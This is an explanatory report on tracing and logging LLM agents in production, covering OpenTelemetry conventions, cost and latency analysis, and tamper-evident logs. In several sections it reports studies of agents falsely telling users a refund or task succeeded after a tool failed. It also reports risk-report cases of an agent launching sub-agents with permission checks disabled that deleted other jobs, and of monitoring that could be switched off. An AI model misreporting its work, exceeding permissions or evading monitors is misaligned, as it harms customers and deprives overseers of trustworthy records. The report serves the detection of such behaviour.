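# Per-request tracing and logging for monitoring LLM agents in production

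## What is a trace of an LLM agent, and how does it differ from a dashboard?

A trace is the linked record of everything a computer system did to serve one request. Engineers have long used traces to find the slow or broken parts of large online services, and companies now keep them for LLM agents too.

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers usually bill by the token. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of steps. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model decides what to do next, the program does it, and the result goes back to the model. The loop runs until the task is complete, a resource limit is reached, or the surrounding platform intervenes. Nobody knows beforehand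 how many passes or tokens a request will take.

Most of the steps that matter to a customer are tool calls. A model can only write text, so to look up an order or pay out a refund, it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result. Developers put a description of each tool in the model's prompt so that it can request the tools available (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on AgentOps*).

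### Logs, metrics and traces

Operators of online services were collecting logs, metrics and traces well before agents arrived. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats much of the industry uses for such data, defines all three. A log is a timestamped message from a component, such as a web server recording that it received a request at 13:26:23. It need not belong to any particular user's request. A metric is a number summarised over a period of time, such as an error rate or requests per second. A trace follows a single request through the system. It consists of spans, which are timed steps such as a database query, arranged in a tree under a root span that covers the whole request.

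Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large services, defines a dashboard as an application, usually web-based, that gives a summary view of a service's core metrics. The chapter recommends four metrics above all: latency (how long requests take), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the system is). You can calculate the first three from a complete set of traces, but you can't reconstruct the traces from the metrics. For example, an error rate of 2% doesn't show which requests failed or what happened inside them.

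Modern tracing owes much to Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that Google had already run for over two years. Its motivating example was web search, where one query might go to many hundreds of servers, each searching its own piece of the index, and to separate systems for advertisements, spelling, images and news. An engineer who looked only at the total time could tell that search was slow but might not know which of these services, each built by a different team, was at fault.

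Dapper gives every traced request a trace id, a 64-bit number that is almost certainly unique, and each call from one service to the next carries that number. Each span also has its own id and the id of its parent, the step that triggered it. A program can later collect all the spans with the same trace id across machines and rebuild the tree. Earlier research systems had used the same idea. Others inferred statistically which messages belonged together, which is easier to install but needs more data to be accurate. Tagging was practical at Google because nearly all its software shared a few common libraries, so a small team could add the tracing code there without changing other teams' programs.

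Two of Dapper's design choices matter for agents. It kept only a fraction of traces, and Sigelman and colleagues found that one request in thousands was enough for many common uses. It also stored the names of the calls between services but not their contents, because the contents might include private information. These choices work well for finding a slow server, because it is slow for many requests and the timings are enough to identify it. A rare false statement to a customer is much harder to find, because the sample will probably miss the request, and even if the trace is kept, it won't include what the agent said.

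### Why "success" means less for an agent

Even before LLM agents, a success status code did not guarantee a good result. A web server that returns HTTP 200, the code for success, has usually done its job, but Google's chapter counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an implicit error and warns that only end-to-end tests of the system can detect it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add the black shoes to the cart when a customer clicks on them.

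The difference between a trace and a dashboard matters more for agents than for ordinary software. A bug in a shopping cart is usually in fixed code, so a tester who repeats the same clicks has a fair chance of reproducing it. Steinder and Franke point out that an agent may behave differently on each run even with identical inputs, so replaying a failed request may not reproduce the failure, and the record of the original run may be the only evidence. They also argue that ordinary programs report their own status faithfully, whereas a capable agent under pressure can fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure. Their position paper relies on other researchers' experiments for that last claim.

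In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) survey how organisations operate agents and describe two hypothetical cases in which everything returns success but the outcome is bad. In one, a patient asks a medical scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one. In the other, an expenses agent reads a receipt for a sightseeing tour, classes it as a conference activity and reimburses it.

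The expenses case is difficult for tracing as well as for dashboards. A conventional trace would show a normal sequence of steps (read the receipt, classify it, check the policy, pay), all completed without error. The mistake would be visible only by comparing the text of the receipt with the classification. Wang and colleagues conclude that agent traces need the inputs and outputs of every step, which Dapper left out.

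They also ran an experiment relevant to whether it is enough to check the final result and ignore the steps. They built 32 small tasks, such as order updates, ran each three times and planted a fault in most of the runs, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. When an evaluator merely told the agent at the end that it had failed, and the agent then repaired its work, the final state was correct in 99% of runs. Yet only half of the runs had avoided an unsafe operation, the same share as with no repair, because restoring the wrong customer's order, for example, doesn't undo the fact that the agent changed it. Checking only the final state would have passed nearly all of these runs.

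### A refund that never happened

Suppose a customer asks a shop's refund agent for money back on an order (the example and its timings are invented). The agent makes three model calls and two tool calls. Each call has its own span, and an agent span covers the whole request, so the trace has six spans.

| Span | What happened | Time | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Customer asks for a refund and gets a reply | 4.0 s | success |
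| Model call | Model requests the order lookup | 0.9 s | success |
| Tool call: order lookup | Tool returns the order | 0.3 s | success |
| Model call | Model requests the refund | 1.1 s | success |
| Tool call: refund | Tool returns an error and no money moves | 0.5 s | error |
| Model call | Model writes that the shop has issued the refund | 1.2 s | success |

The agent span counts as a success because the program finished without crashing and sent a reply. A dashboard of requests would record one more success and a latency of 4.0 seconds, neither of which stands out. The trace shows the error and, in the next span, the false reply.

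A better dashboard would count the failed refund. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends charting each tool's error rate. If the refund tool had broken down altogether, the shop would learn of it sooner from this chart than by reading traces. But the chart would show the same error for an honest agent that told the customer the refund had failed and passed the case to a human. The two agents differ in how they responded to the error, and a separate error count for each tool doesn't connect an error to the agent's later steps.

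LLM agents sometimes claim to have completed tasks they failed, at least in tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of customer-service agents from eight model families, with simulated customers and a database that showed what had changed. In one example, an airline agent tells the customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. Advani classified the closing messages by their wording, and a hand check of 200 agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases. These false claims occurred in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was fixed.

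The refund example is simpler than most such cases would be, because its tool reports the error openly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model unusable tool results and varied how the failure appeared. Under a typical deployment prompt, the model never misled the user when the tool returned an explicit error. But when the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value in place of the answer, 45.3% of replies were dishonest, meaning the model either asserted a value it did not have or invented a reason for withholding one. Most of that work used one model, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, and the questions were requests for information, not actions like refunds.

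In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models with no special instructions about failures and found that 22.8% of replies claimed a success that a visible failure ruled out. These claims were concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user forced a choice of answers and close to zero when the user asked neutrally. The tasks were synthetic and mostly a single step long, and different prompts came with different tasks, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

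Together, these results suggest that an agent will mostly report a failure honestly when the error message is plain and the customer is patient, and that the refund example is rare. They also suggest a version that is harder to detect, in which the refund tool returns "ok" with an empty result. All six spans then count as successes, the chart of tool errors stays flat, and a trace that holds only timings and status codes shows nothing wrong. Only comparing the text of the tool's result with the agent's reply would reveal the false claim.

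### Harmful and deceptive outputs

In this report, a harmful output is a reply or action that damages the user, the operator or someone else, or would do so if they relied on it. A deceptive output gives the user a false account of what the system did or found, when the system's own record shows otherwise. The refund message is both harmful and deceptive, because the customer waits for money that is not coming and the trace contains the error that contradicts the message.

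Many outputs are harmful or deceptive but not both. The scheduling agent that cancels an appointment too early does harm even if it admits it immediately. An agent that claims to have checked a web page that never loaded has deceived the user, even if the page would have supported what it said. Sentry's guide describes an agent that picks the wrong tool, gets outdated information and summarises it accurately. That reply is wrong and may be harmful, but it isn't deceptive in this sense because it matches what the agent found. The invented excuses that Sethi and colleagues describe are deceptive because they misreport what happened. For example, a model calls the balance tool, receives garbage, and then says it has no access to account balances.

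An agent's claims should be checked against the record of its run. Whether the model intended to mislead is a separate and much harder question. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case that shows why the agent's own account is not enough. A travel-booking agent announced that a booking was complete, without evidence that it was, and had already put both flights in the user's real calendar as "confirmed". The paper recommends judging a run by what the tools observed and what the agent left behind. However, if a refund tool wrongly returns a confirmation and the agent passes it on to the customer, the trace will contain the same error.

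The right trace is clearly useful, but an operator with many thousands of requests a day has to find it first. Once someone knows a pattern, such as a failed tool call followed by a claim of success, they can count it and put the count on a dashboard. The case for reading single traces therefore rests largely on bad outputs that nobody has yet thought to count. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) offers some support because it found that coding agents with similar success rates on a benchmark worked in substantially different ways, which the average did not show. But working differently is not in itself harmful. The guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that much of what practitioners know about analysing such records comes from informal experiments and anecdote. It is therefore still unclear whether reading single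 traces finds rare bad outputs that averages hide.

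## What does a trace record, and what does it leave out?

A trace contains only what the tracing software stored. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for generative AI, a shared list of span types and field names that lets one company's tools read traces from another company's agents. Depending on one setting, a trace of the refund agent that follows these conventions could contain everything a reader needs to expose the false reply, or almost none of it.

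Reports conflict on whether OpenTelemetry released a stable version of these conventions in 2026. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gave their status as "Development" in April 2026. Under the conventions, tracing software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names unless the operator switches it to the newest ones. Two programs that both follow the rules may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

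### What goes into each span

The basic unit is a single call to a model. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each call gets a span, with details stored in named values called attributes. Only two attributes are required for every call: the kind of operation (usually "chat") and the provider. The software should add the model's name and a conversation identifier if it has them, and an error type if the call failed. OpenTelemetry also recommends recording the token counts, settings such as temperature, and why the model stopped generating text.

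Some of these values are less reliable than they look. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may record the wrong company as the provider. The requested model and the model that generated the response have separate attributes, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613".

When a customer comes back the next day to ask where the money is, the new request produces a new trace, and the conversation identifier links it to the first. OpenTelemetry specifies recording the identifier only where it is readily available, for instance when the agent framework (the library on which a developer builds an agent) manages the chat history. Developers who manage the history themselves must add the identifier if they want it.

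Token counts are also easy to misread. A provider can cache part of a prompt so that it doesn't have to process the same text again on the next call. The conventions have separate counts for tokens written to the cache and tokens read from it. The input total should already include both, so adding them to it counts them twice. As of April 2026, there was no separate count for reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. If the provider includes them in the output total, long reasoning followed by a short reply can have the same count as a long reply.

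OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an "invoke agent" span, which covers one run of an agent and includes the agent's name and version if available. The conventions distinguish an agent that runs inside the operator's own program from one that another company hosts, such as an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service. The operator can time a call to a hosted agent and keep the reply, but the steps in between happen on the host's computers and appear in the trace only if the host supplies them.

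Running a tool has its own operation name, "execute tool". A workflow runs several agents or steps in an order the developer has fixed. In April 2026, workflows had no operation name of their own, though developers could record them under a custom name.

Under these conventions the refund agent's six spans would look roughly like this (the token counts, like the timings, are invented).

| Span | Without content capture | Added by content capture |
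| --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent` | Agent's name, conversation identifier, 4.0 s | Customer's message and the final reply |
| `chat` | Model, provider, 700 tokens in, 30 out, 0.9 s | Request to look up the order |
| `execute_tool` | Name of the lookup tool, 0.3 s | Order number and order details |
| `chat` | Model, provider, 900 tokens in, 35 out, 1.1 s | Order details and the request for a refund |
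| `execute_tool` | Name of the refund tool, error type, 0.5 s | Refund amount and the text of the error |
| `chat` | Model, provider, 1,000 tokens in, 45 out, 1.2 s | Text of the error and the reply claiming a refund |

The data in the right-hand column is opt-in. OpenTelemetry stores prompts, replies and system instructions only if the operator turns this on, and it warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. With content capture off, the last span shows 1,000 input tokens, 45 output tokens and no error, which is identical to the span an honest reply of the same length would produce.

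With it on, the last span is the best place to check the reply. The messages sent to a model include the results of earlier tool calls, each with that call's ID. The final model call therefore has the refund error in its input and the false claim in its output, so a reader can compare the two without opening another span.

### Where to capture the data

A trace's contents also depend on where the operator collects it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and proposes ten yes-or-no criteria for comparing ways of logging an agent. Three concern where the logging happens: across a whole run, at individual model and tool calls, or in messages between agents and other components. Five concern what the log records: the state and identity of the agents, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost,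 reasoning, and permissions. The other two concern whether the logging runs inside the agent's software or intercepts traffic at a boundary.

Under the criteria, timestamps and status codes don't count as inputs and results, so the refund trace would fail that test without content capture.

Most of the 16 logging studies that the survey compares collect data from inside the agent's software. A developer wraps the functions that call models and tools, or registers callbacks, which are functions that the framework runs at each step. AgentTrace, for example, wraps an agent's public methods. This approach gives the most complete record of the agent's own logic: which agent acted, at which step, with what arguments and under which parent span. But it depends on the framework exposing those steps, and it misses whatever happens outside the wrapped code. If a coding agent runs a script that deletes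 a folder, a wrapper around the tool will record the command and whatever the script printed, but it may not record the deletion.

A gateway is a server through which an operator routes its agents' model calls. It can store the full prompt and reply of every call, whatever framework the agent uses, and since prompts usually repeat earlier tool results, it records many of those too. It misses any call that bypasses it, and anything a tool does that the agent doesn't pass back to the model. Three model calls made for one refund may also look unrelated unless the agent attaches the trace id to each. Operators can also put a gateway between agents and their tools, and the survey describes one such system that links each action to the agent that delegated it and to the authorisation behind it.

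Monitoring the operating system shows what the agent's program did to the machine. AgentSight, another system in the survey, does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the core of the operating system. It also monitors the interface the agent uses to encrypt its messages, so it can capture conversations with the model without any change to the agent. AgentSight could record the folder's deletion, but it tracks processes and files rather than tasks, so someone would still have to work out which customer's request led to it. It also can't follow a request to another company's computers. It would record the refund tool's message to a payment company, but not what that company did with it.

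Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems combine an inside view with an outside one. With both, an operator could test a claim like the refund agent's by checking that each tool span reporting a payment has a matching message to the payment company.

### Gaps inside a detailed trace

According to the survey, detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. The research systems it compares generally record inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer record reasoning, permissions, or how one agent's work led to another's. Commercial tracing products may do better or worse, but OpenTelemetry's list of attributes for a model call also has none for what the agent had permission to do.

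The same action can be routine or a violation, depending on the agent's permissions. If the refund agent pays out $400, a trace with content capture on shows the amount. A reviewer also needs to know the agent's refund limit at the time, but that may be in a configuration file that someone has since changed.

Wang and colleagues note that records in a shared format may still differ in meaning. Many systems use hand-written rules to convert logs from different frameworks into a shared format, and these rules need extending for each new log format. FOAP, one of the systems Wang and colleagues review, uses a language model instead, but in its own tests the success rate could fall as the events became more varied.

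When several agents handle one request, their records may not be linked. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, passes engineers' requests to specialised agents. Five of the agents, including the orchestrator, trace their own model and tool calls, but each writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. The researchers point out that people could follow a request directly if the agents passed each other the trace context (the ids that Dapper passed between servers). Without it, the orchestrator's log shows that it delegated a task and got an answer, but not the failed tool call behind that answer.

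A trace may lack the model's reasoning even if the operator stores every word it receives. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of a report by the developer of the Claude models, says that Anthropic has summarised its models' thinking by default since Claude Opus 4. Under a newer measure, a smaller model also replaces remarks of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls with shorter paraphrases. Anthropic does this to stop others from training models on the text, and at the report's cut-off date in July 2026 it did so only for Claude Fable 5.

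Even with full content capture, an operator's trace contains only a paraphrase of the model's reasoning. If the original reasoning said that the refund had failed and the paraphrase omitted this, the operator cannot recover it from its own trace. Systems such as Watson try to reconstruct missing reasoning afterwards, but their output is an inference. The original reasoning may also not have been truthful.

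Traces can also leave out content because of its size. OpenTelemetry lets tracing software filter or shorten messages, and it recommends omitting the descriptions of available tools by default because they can be large. If a trace keeps only the first 2,000 characters of a tool's result, it will lose any error message after that point. A reviewer may then think the agent made up a reply that was accurate, or fail to notice that a reply was false. Without the tool descriptions, the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent ignored a tool for checking the refund's status or never had one.

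The model's own output can also stop short because it reached its token limit, in which case the recorded reason for stopping should be "length". If the reason is "stop" but the text breaks off mid-sentence, the tracing software probably cut it.

### Traffic that nobody recorded

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed that a safety system had stopped keeping records. The company runs classifiers, programs that check exchanges with its models and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the report, a flag meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. As a result, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review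 mechanisms".

The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. rud.is reports the same flag, dates and numbers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same document, also attributes the gap to an "internal use" flag.

A chart of flagged exchanges on those platforms would have shown zero for eleven months, whether or not any contractor had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

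Anthropic had lost the alarms but still had the transcripts, so it had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with potentially both harmless and harmful uses.

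How reassuring that is depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, because humans read only those 92 transcripts. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

In a second case from the same report, there was no transcript. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and the company wasn't monitoring those either. People noticed when one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record, because deliberate sabotage would have left the same jobs missing.

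A company can store a transcript that no person or program ever reads. thezvi quotes the report's description of how Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of its models. For most internal users, one automated monitor read all outputs with extended thinking from the most common agent programs. Another, which also read the prompts, covered 25% of potentially consequential tool calls by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from monitoring, though it logged most of that traffic.

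Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, and withheld the details from the public version of the report. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the setup in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

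### Tamper-evident logs

Even a complete trace is only useful if nobody has changed it. An engineer might alter it to hide a mistake, an intruder might alter it to hide a break-in, and an agent with access to the right files could alter its own log. According to thezvi, Anthropic's monitors check for attempts by an agent to make itself or other agents harder to observe.

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's hash covers both the entry itself and the hash before it. If H is the hash function, then

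h₁ = H(entry₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ) for every later entry.

Suppose someone changes the refund tool's span, the fifth of the six, from "error" to "success". The entry no longer matches h₅. They can calculate a new h₅, but that changes h₆, which depends on it. An auditor who already has the original h₆ can recalculate the chain and find that it doesn't match.

The outside copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log can rewrite any entry and recalculate every hash after it, producing a consistent chain. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Operators therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to someone who can't alter the log, or to a separate server that the agent can't reach. Entries written since the last of these checkpoints don't have this protection until the next one.

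Checking a simple chain means recalculating every hash up to the checkpoint, which is slow for a large log. A Merkle tree avoids this. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. To prove that a span is in the log, the operator has to show only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or 20 for a million. Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, works this way.

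Neither design ensures that a log is true or complete when it is written. The refund agent's false reply would get a valid hash like any other entry. If the failed tool call never reached the log, the other five spans would form a valid chain without it. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the flagged exchanges were never in the log, so an intact chain would have proved only that nobody had altered the log afterward. To find missing entries, an operator has to compare the trace with a record that someone else keeps, such as the payment company's list of refunds or the model provider's count of calls.

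## What do token counts, cost and latency reveal about a single request?

Even with content capture off, a trace has the token counts and timings of every step. An operator can use them to work out what a request cost, which step made it slow and whether the agent got stuck. They are much less useful for judging whether the agent's reply was true.

### What a request costs

Model providers charge one price for ordinary input tokens, a lower price for cached ones and a higher price for output. The cost of a request is the sum over its model calls:

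cost = Σ (uᵢ × p_u + cᵢ × p_c + oᵢ × p_o)

Here uᵢ, cᵢ and oᵢ are the uncached input, cached input and output tokens of call i, and each p is the matching price per token. Some providers charge extra for writing text to the cache, which adds a fourth term.

Suppose the refund agent has longer instructions than in the earlier table, so its three model calls take 2,000, 2,600 and 3,000 input tokens and produce 350 output tokens in total. At assumed prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and with no caching, the 7,600 input tokens cost $0.0304 and the output costs $0.007, or about $0.037 altogether.

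The input cost of a run grows faster than the number of calls, because the agent resends the whole conversation with each call. If the context starts at s tokens and grows by g tokens a step, n calls send ns + gn(n−1)/2 input tokens. An agent that starts at 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 a step sends 350,000 tokens over 25 calls, which costs $1.40 at $4 per million tokens, before caching. Over 50 calls it sends 1,325,000 tokens for $5.30, nearly four times as much.

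### What caching changes

A provider can reuse its work on a cached prompt only when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that caching can reduce the price of the repeated tokens to about a tenth. In the 50-call example, only 51,000 of the input tokens are new. If the rest all come from the cache at $0.40 per million, the input costs $0.71 instead of $5.30. Charges for rereading the context on every call still make up over 70% of that $0.71.

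In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings from prompt caching in web research agents, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Compared with prompts that began with a random identifier to defeat the cache, the best caching strategy for each model cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. But caching everything made GPT-4o about 9% slower to start replying, probably because the provider spent time storing tool results that it would not reuse.

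Caches also expire. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens. Most misses came after the user had paused. Some appeared once the gap passed five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. If the agent in the 50-call example waits an hour for the user's answer before its last call, that call's input costs about $0.20 instead of $0.024, so the trace would show a jump in cost caused only by the user's delay.

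The type of token that costs the most depends on the work. In those coding sessions, rereading cached context accounted for 59.5% of the cost and output for only 11.2%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output accounted for 51.1%, even though the cache hit rate was almost the same. Prices and context length each explain some of the difference. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens in Smékal's short, self-contained tasks and about 0.3% in the coding sessions, where a typical step reread 119,000 tokens and wrote 214.

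### Where the time goes

A model call has two parts. The time to first token is the wait before any output appears, while the request queues and the model processes the prompt. Generation time is the number of output tokens divided by the speed at which the model produces them. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models both, along with the time an agent spends in tools. For steps that run one after another:

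latency = Σ (time to first token + output tokens ÷ speed) + Σ tool time

In the refund trace, the model calls take 3.2 of the 4.0 seconds and the tools take 0.8. The refund tool accounts for half a second of that, so speeding it up would shorten the customer's wait by at most half a second. If the model generates 200 tokens a second, the 350 output tokens take 1.75 seconds, and the other 1.45 seconds of model time are spent waiting for the first token of each call.

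This breakdown needs the right timestamps. Codex's logs have times only for whole blocks of reasoning or text, so Zhu and colleagues had to estimate its time to first token, at about 3.1 seconds a step. *DynAMO* (2026), which describes a scheduler for industrial agents, initially put tool time at zero because nobody had timed the tools. When the researchers timed them, with delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call, tool time's share was 9%.

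Elsewhere, the share of time spent on tools varies widely. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), tools took at most about 29% of the time when Claude Code ran with open models on five benchmarks. *SPORK* (2026) reports 16% to 37% for three other workloads, while tools took about 60% of response time in the developers' sessions. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its container took 31% to 48% of a coding task's time, more than the tools did.

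The bottleneck can also differ between requests to the same application. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found that tools and their environments took the largest or joint-largest share of time in five. But the slowest component changed from request to request, even in a simple system that looks up documents and answers questions about them. An average for the application could therefore lead an engineer to investigate the wrong component. The slow request's spans show where its time went.

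### Parallel steps and the critical path

When steps run in parallel, the durations of their spans can add up to more than the time the customer waited. The wait depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when the request finishes. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order (0.3 seconds), the refund policy (0.4 seconds) and the payment history (2.0 seconds) at the same time. The three spans total 2.7 seconds, but the agent can continue after 2.0 seconds. Halving the payment lookup time would save one second, but even an instant order lookup would save no time.

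To find this path, a reader needs to know when each span started and which steps waited for which. The path is simple for many agents because few of their steps can run in parallel. *SPORK* reports that only 15% to 25% of tool calls on two benchmarks could run in parallel with the call before, because an agent usually needs one result before it can decide what to do next.

### Percentiles and means

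Half of requests fall below the median, and 99% fall below the 99th percentile, or p99. The developers' sessions show how far these can be from the mean.

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Response time | 4.3 min | 38 s | 6.4 min | 44 min |
| One tool call | 18 s | 0.3 s | 14 s | 3.6 min |

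The mean tool call duration was longer than nine out of ten calls took, because a few calls were very slow. Calls of over a minute were 4% of the total but accounted for 85% of all tool time. An engineer who saw only the mean might try to speed up every tool, even though most calls already finish in under a second.

Rare delays also become common when a request has many steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being slow, a request with n steps has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one slow step. That is about 5% for the refund agent's five calls and about 40% for an agent that makes 50. The same applies to steps that run in parallel if the request has to wait for all of them. A search that needs answers from 100 servers would hit a slow one 63% of the time. A latency chart for each tool can therefore look normal while a large share of requests are slow.

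### How much does the same task vary?

An operator needs to know how much cost normally varies before treating an expensive request as a sign of a fault. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests that check the fix. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

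Spending more did not reliably improve the result. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, which suggests that some were repeating work without making progress. Cost was also hard to predict from the task. About 6.7% of the tasks that human experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

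Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to estimate its own token use before starting. The agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but not attempt the fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship. All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

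Running a task once predicts its cost better than asking for an estimate. Smékal ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark, varying the detail in the task description and the model's thinking effort. Predicting the cost of one task from the other four alone gave a typical error of 161%. Adding a single 11-cent run of that task cut the error to 36%. The predictions were for the average cost of each combination of description and thinking effort, which is easier to predict than the cost of a single run, and the evidence covers only five coding tasks.

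The cost of repeated runs under identical conditions typically varied by a factor of 1.34 either side of the middle. At that spread, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest, which roughly agrees with Bai and colleagues' average. An alarm set at 30% above normal would therefore go off often. Replacing a full specification with a short description of what the user wanted also raised the cost, by 30% on average and by 115% on one task.

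### Faults that the numbers expose

A retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing action, is among the easiest faults to see. Yuan and colleagues found a severe case when they ran the model Gemma with its reasoning turned off on a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. Across the benchmark, 95.4% of the agent's 2,757 attempts to edit files failed. Its runs averaged 109 turns, compared with 18 with reasoning on, and the longest reached 786. A dashboard would show that these runs were long and expensive. The traces also show the same edit tool repeatedly returning an error, so an engineer can see what to fix.

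Runaway context appears as an input token count that climbs too fast from one call to the next. If a tool returns an 80,000-token file when the agent needed one line, every later call includes the whole file. At the prices above, the file adds $0.32 to each call without caching and $0.03 with it. The trace shows which tool result came just before the jump.

A sudden fall in the input token count can mean that the agent replaced its context with a summary, as some agents do when the context nears the model's limit. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such compaction in 9.7% of sessions. If the summary leaves out an earlier refund error, a reader who checks only the final model call will miss it.

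Slow tools are easier to find than to explain. On a web-browsing benchmark, *SPORK* reports a median tool time of 1.2 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70 seconds. The delay may come from outside the tool. In Codex, almost a fifth of the time between requesting a tool and getting its result fell outside the tool's own running time. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of the longest gaps came from waiting for someone to approve a command.

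Lost caching is harder to notice because the agent still works. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about private documents, the developer put the current time at the start of the system prompt. Because the time changed on every call, no prompt matched the one before, and the provider charged full price for instructions it had just processed. The fix was to include only the date.

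Of the 120 defects, 108 raised no error and left the answers correct. In a trace, most of them would appear as a cached-token count near zero on calls whose prompts should start with the same long text. But in 22 cases the caching worked and the agent's own count was wrong, so it is useful to check that count against the provider's bill.

Some waste shows up only in a comparison across requests. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 search queries from one production application and found that recurring queries accounted for 67.3% of the searches. Each request had a reason to search, so no single trace would show that the application kept paying for the same answers.

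### Do unusual cost and latency predict harm?

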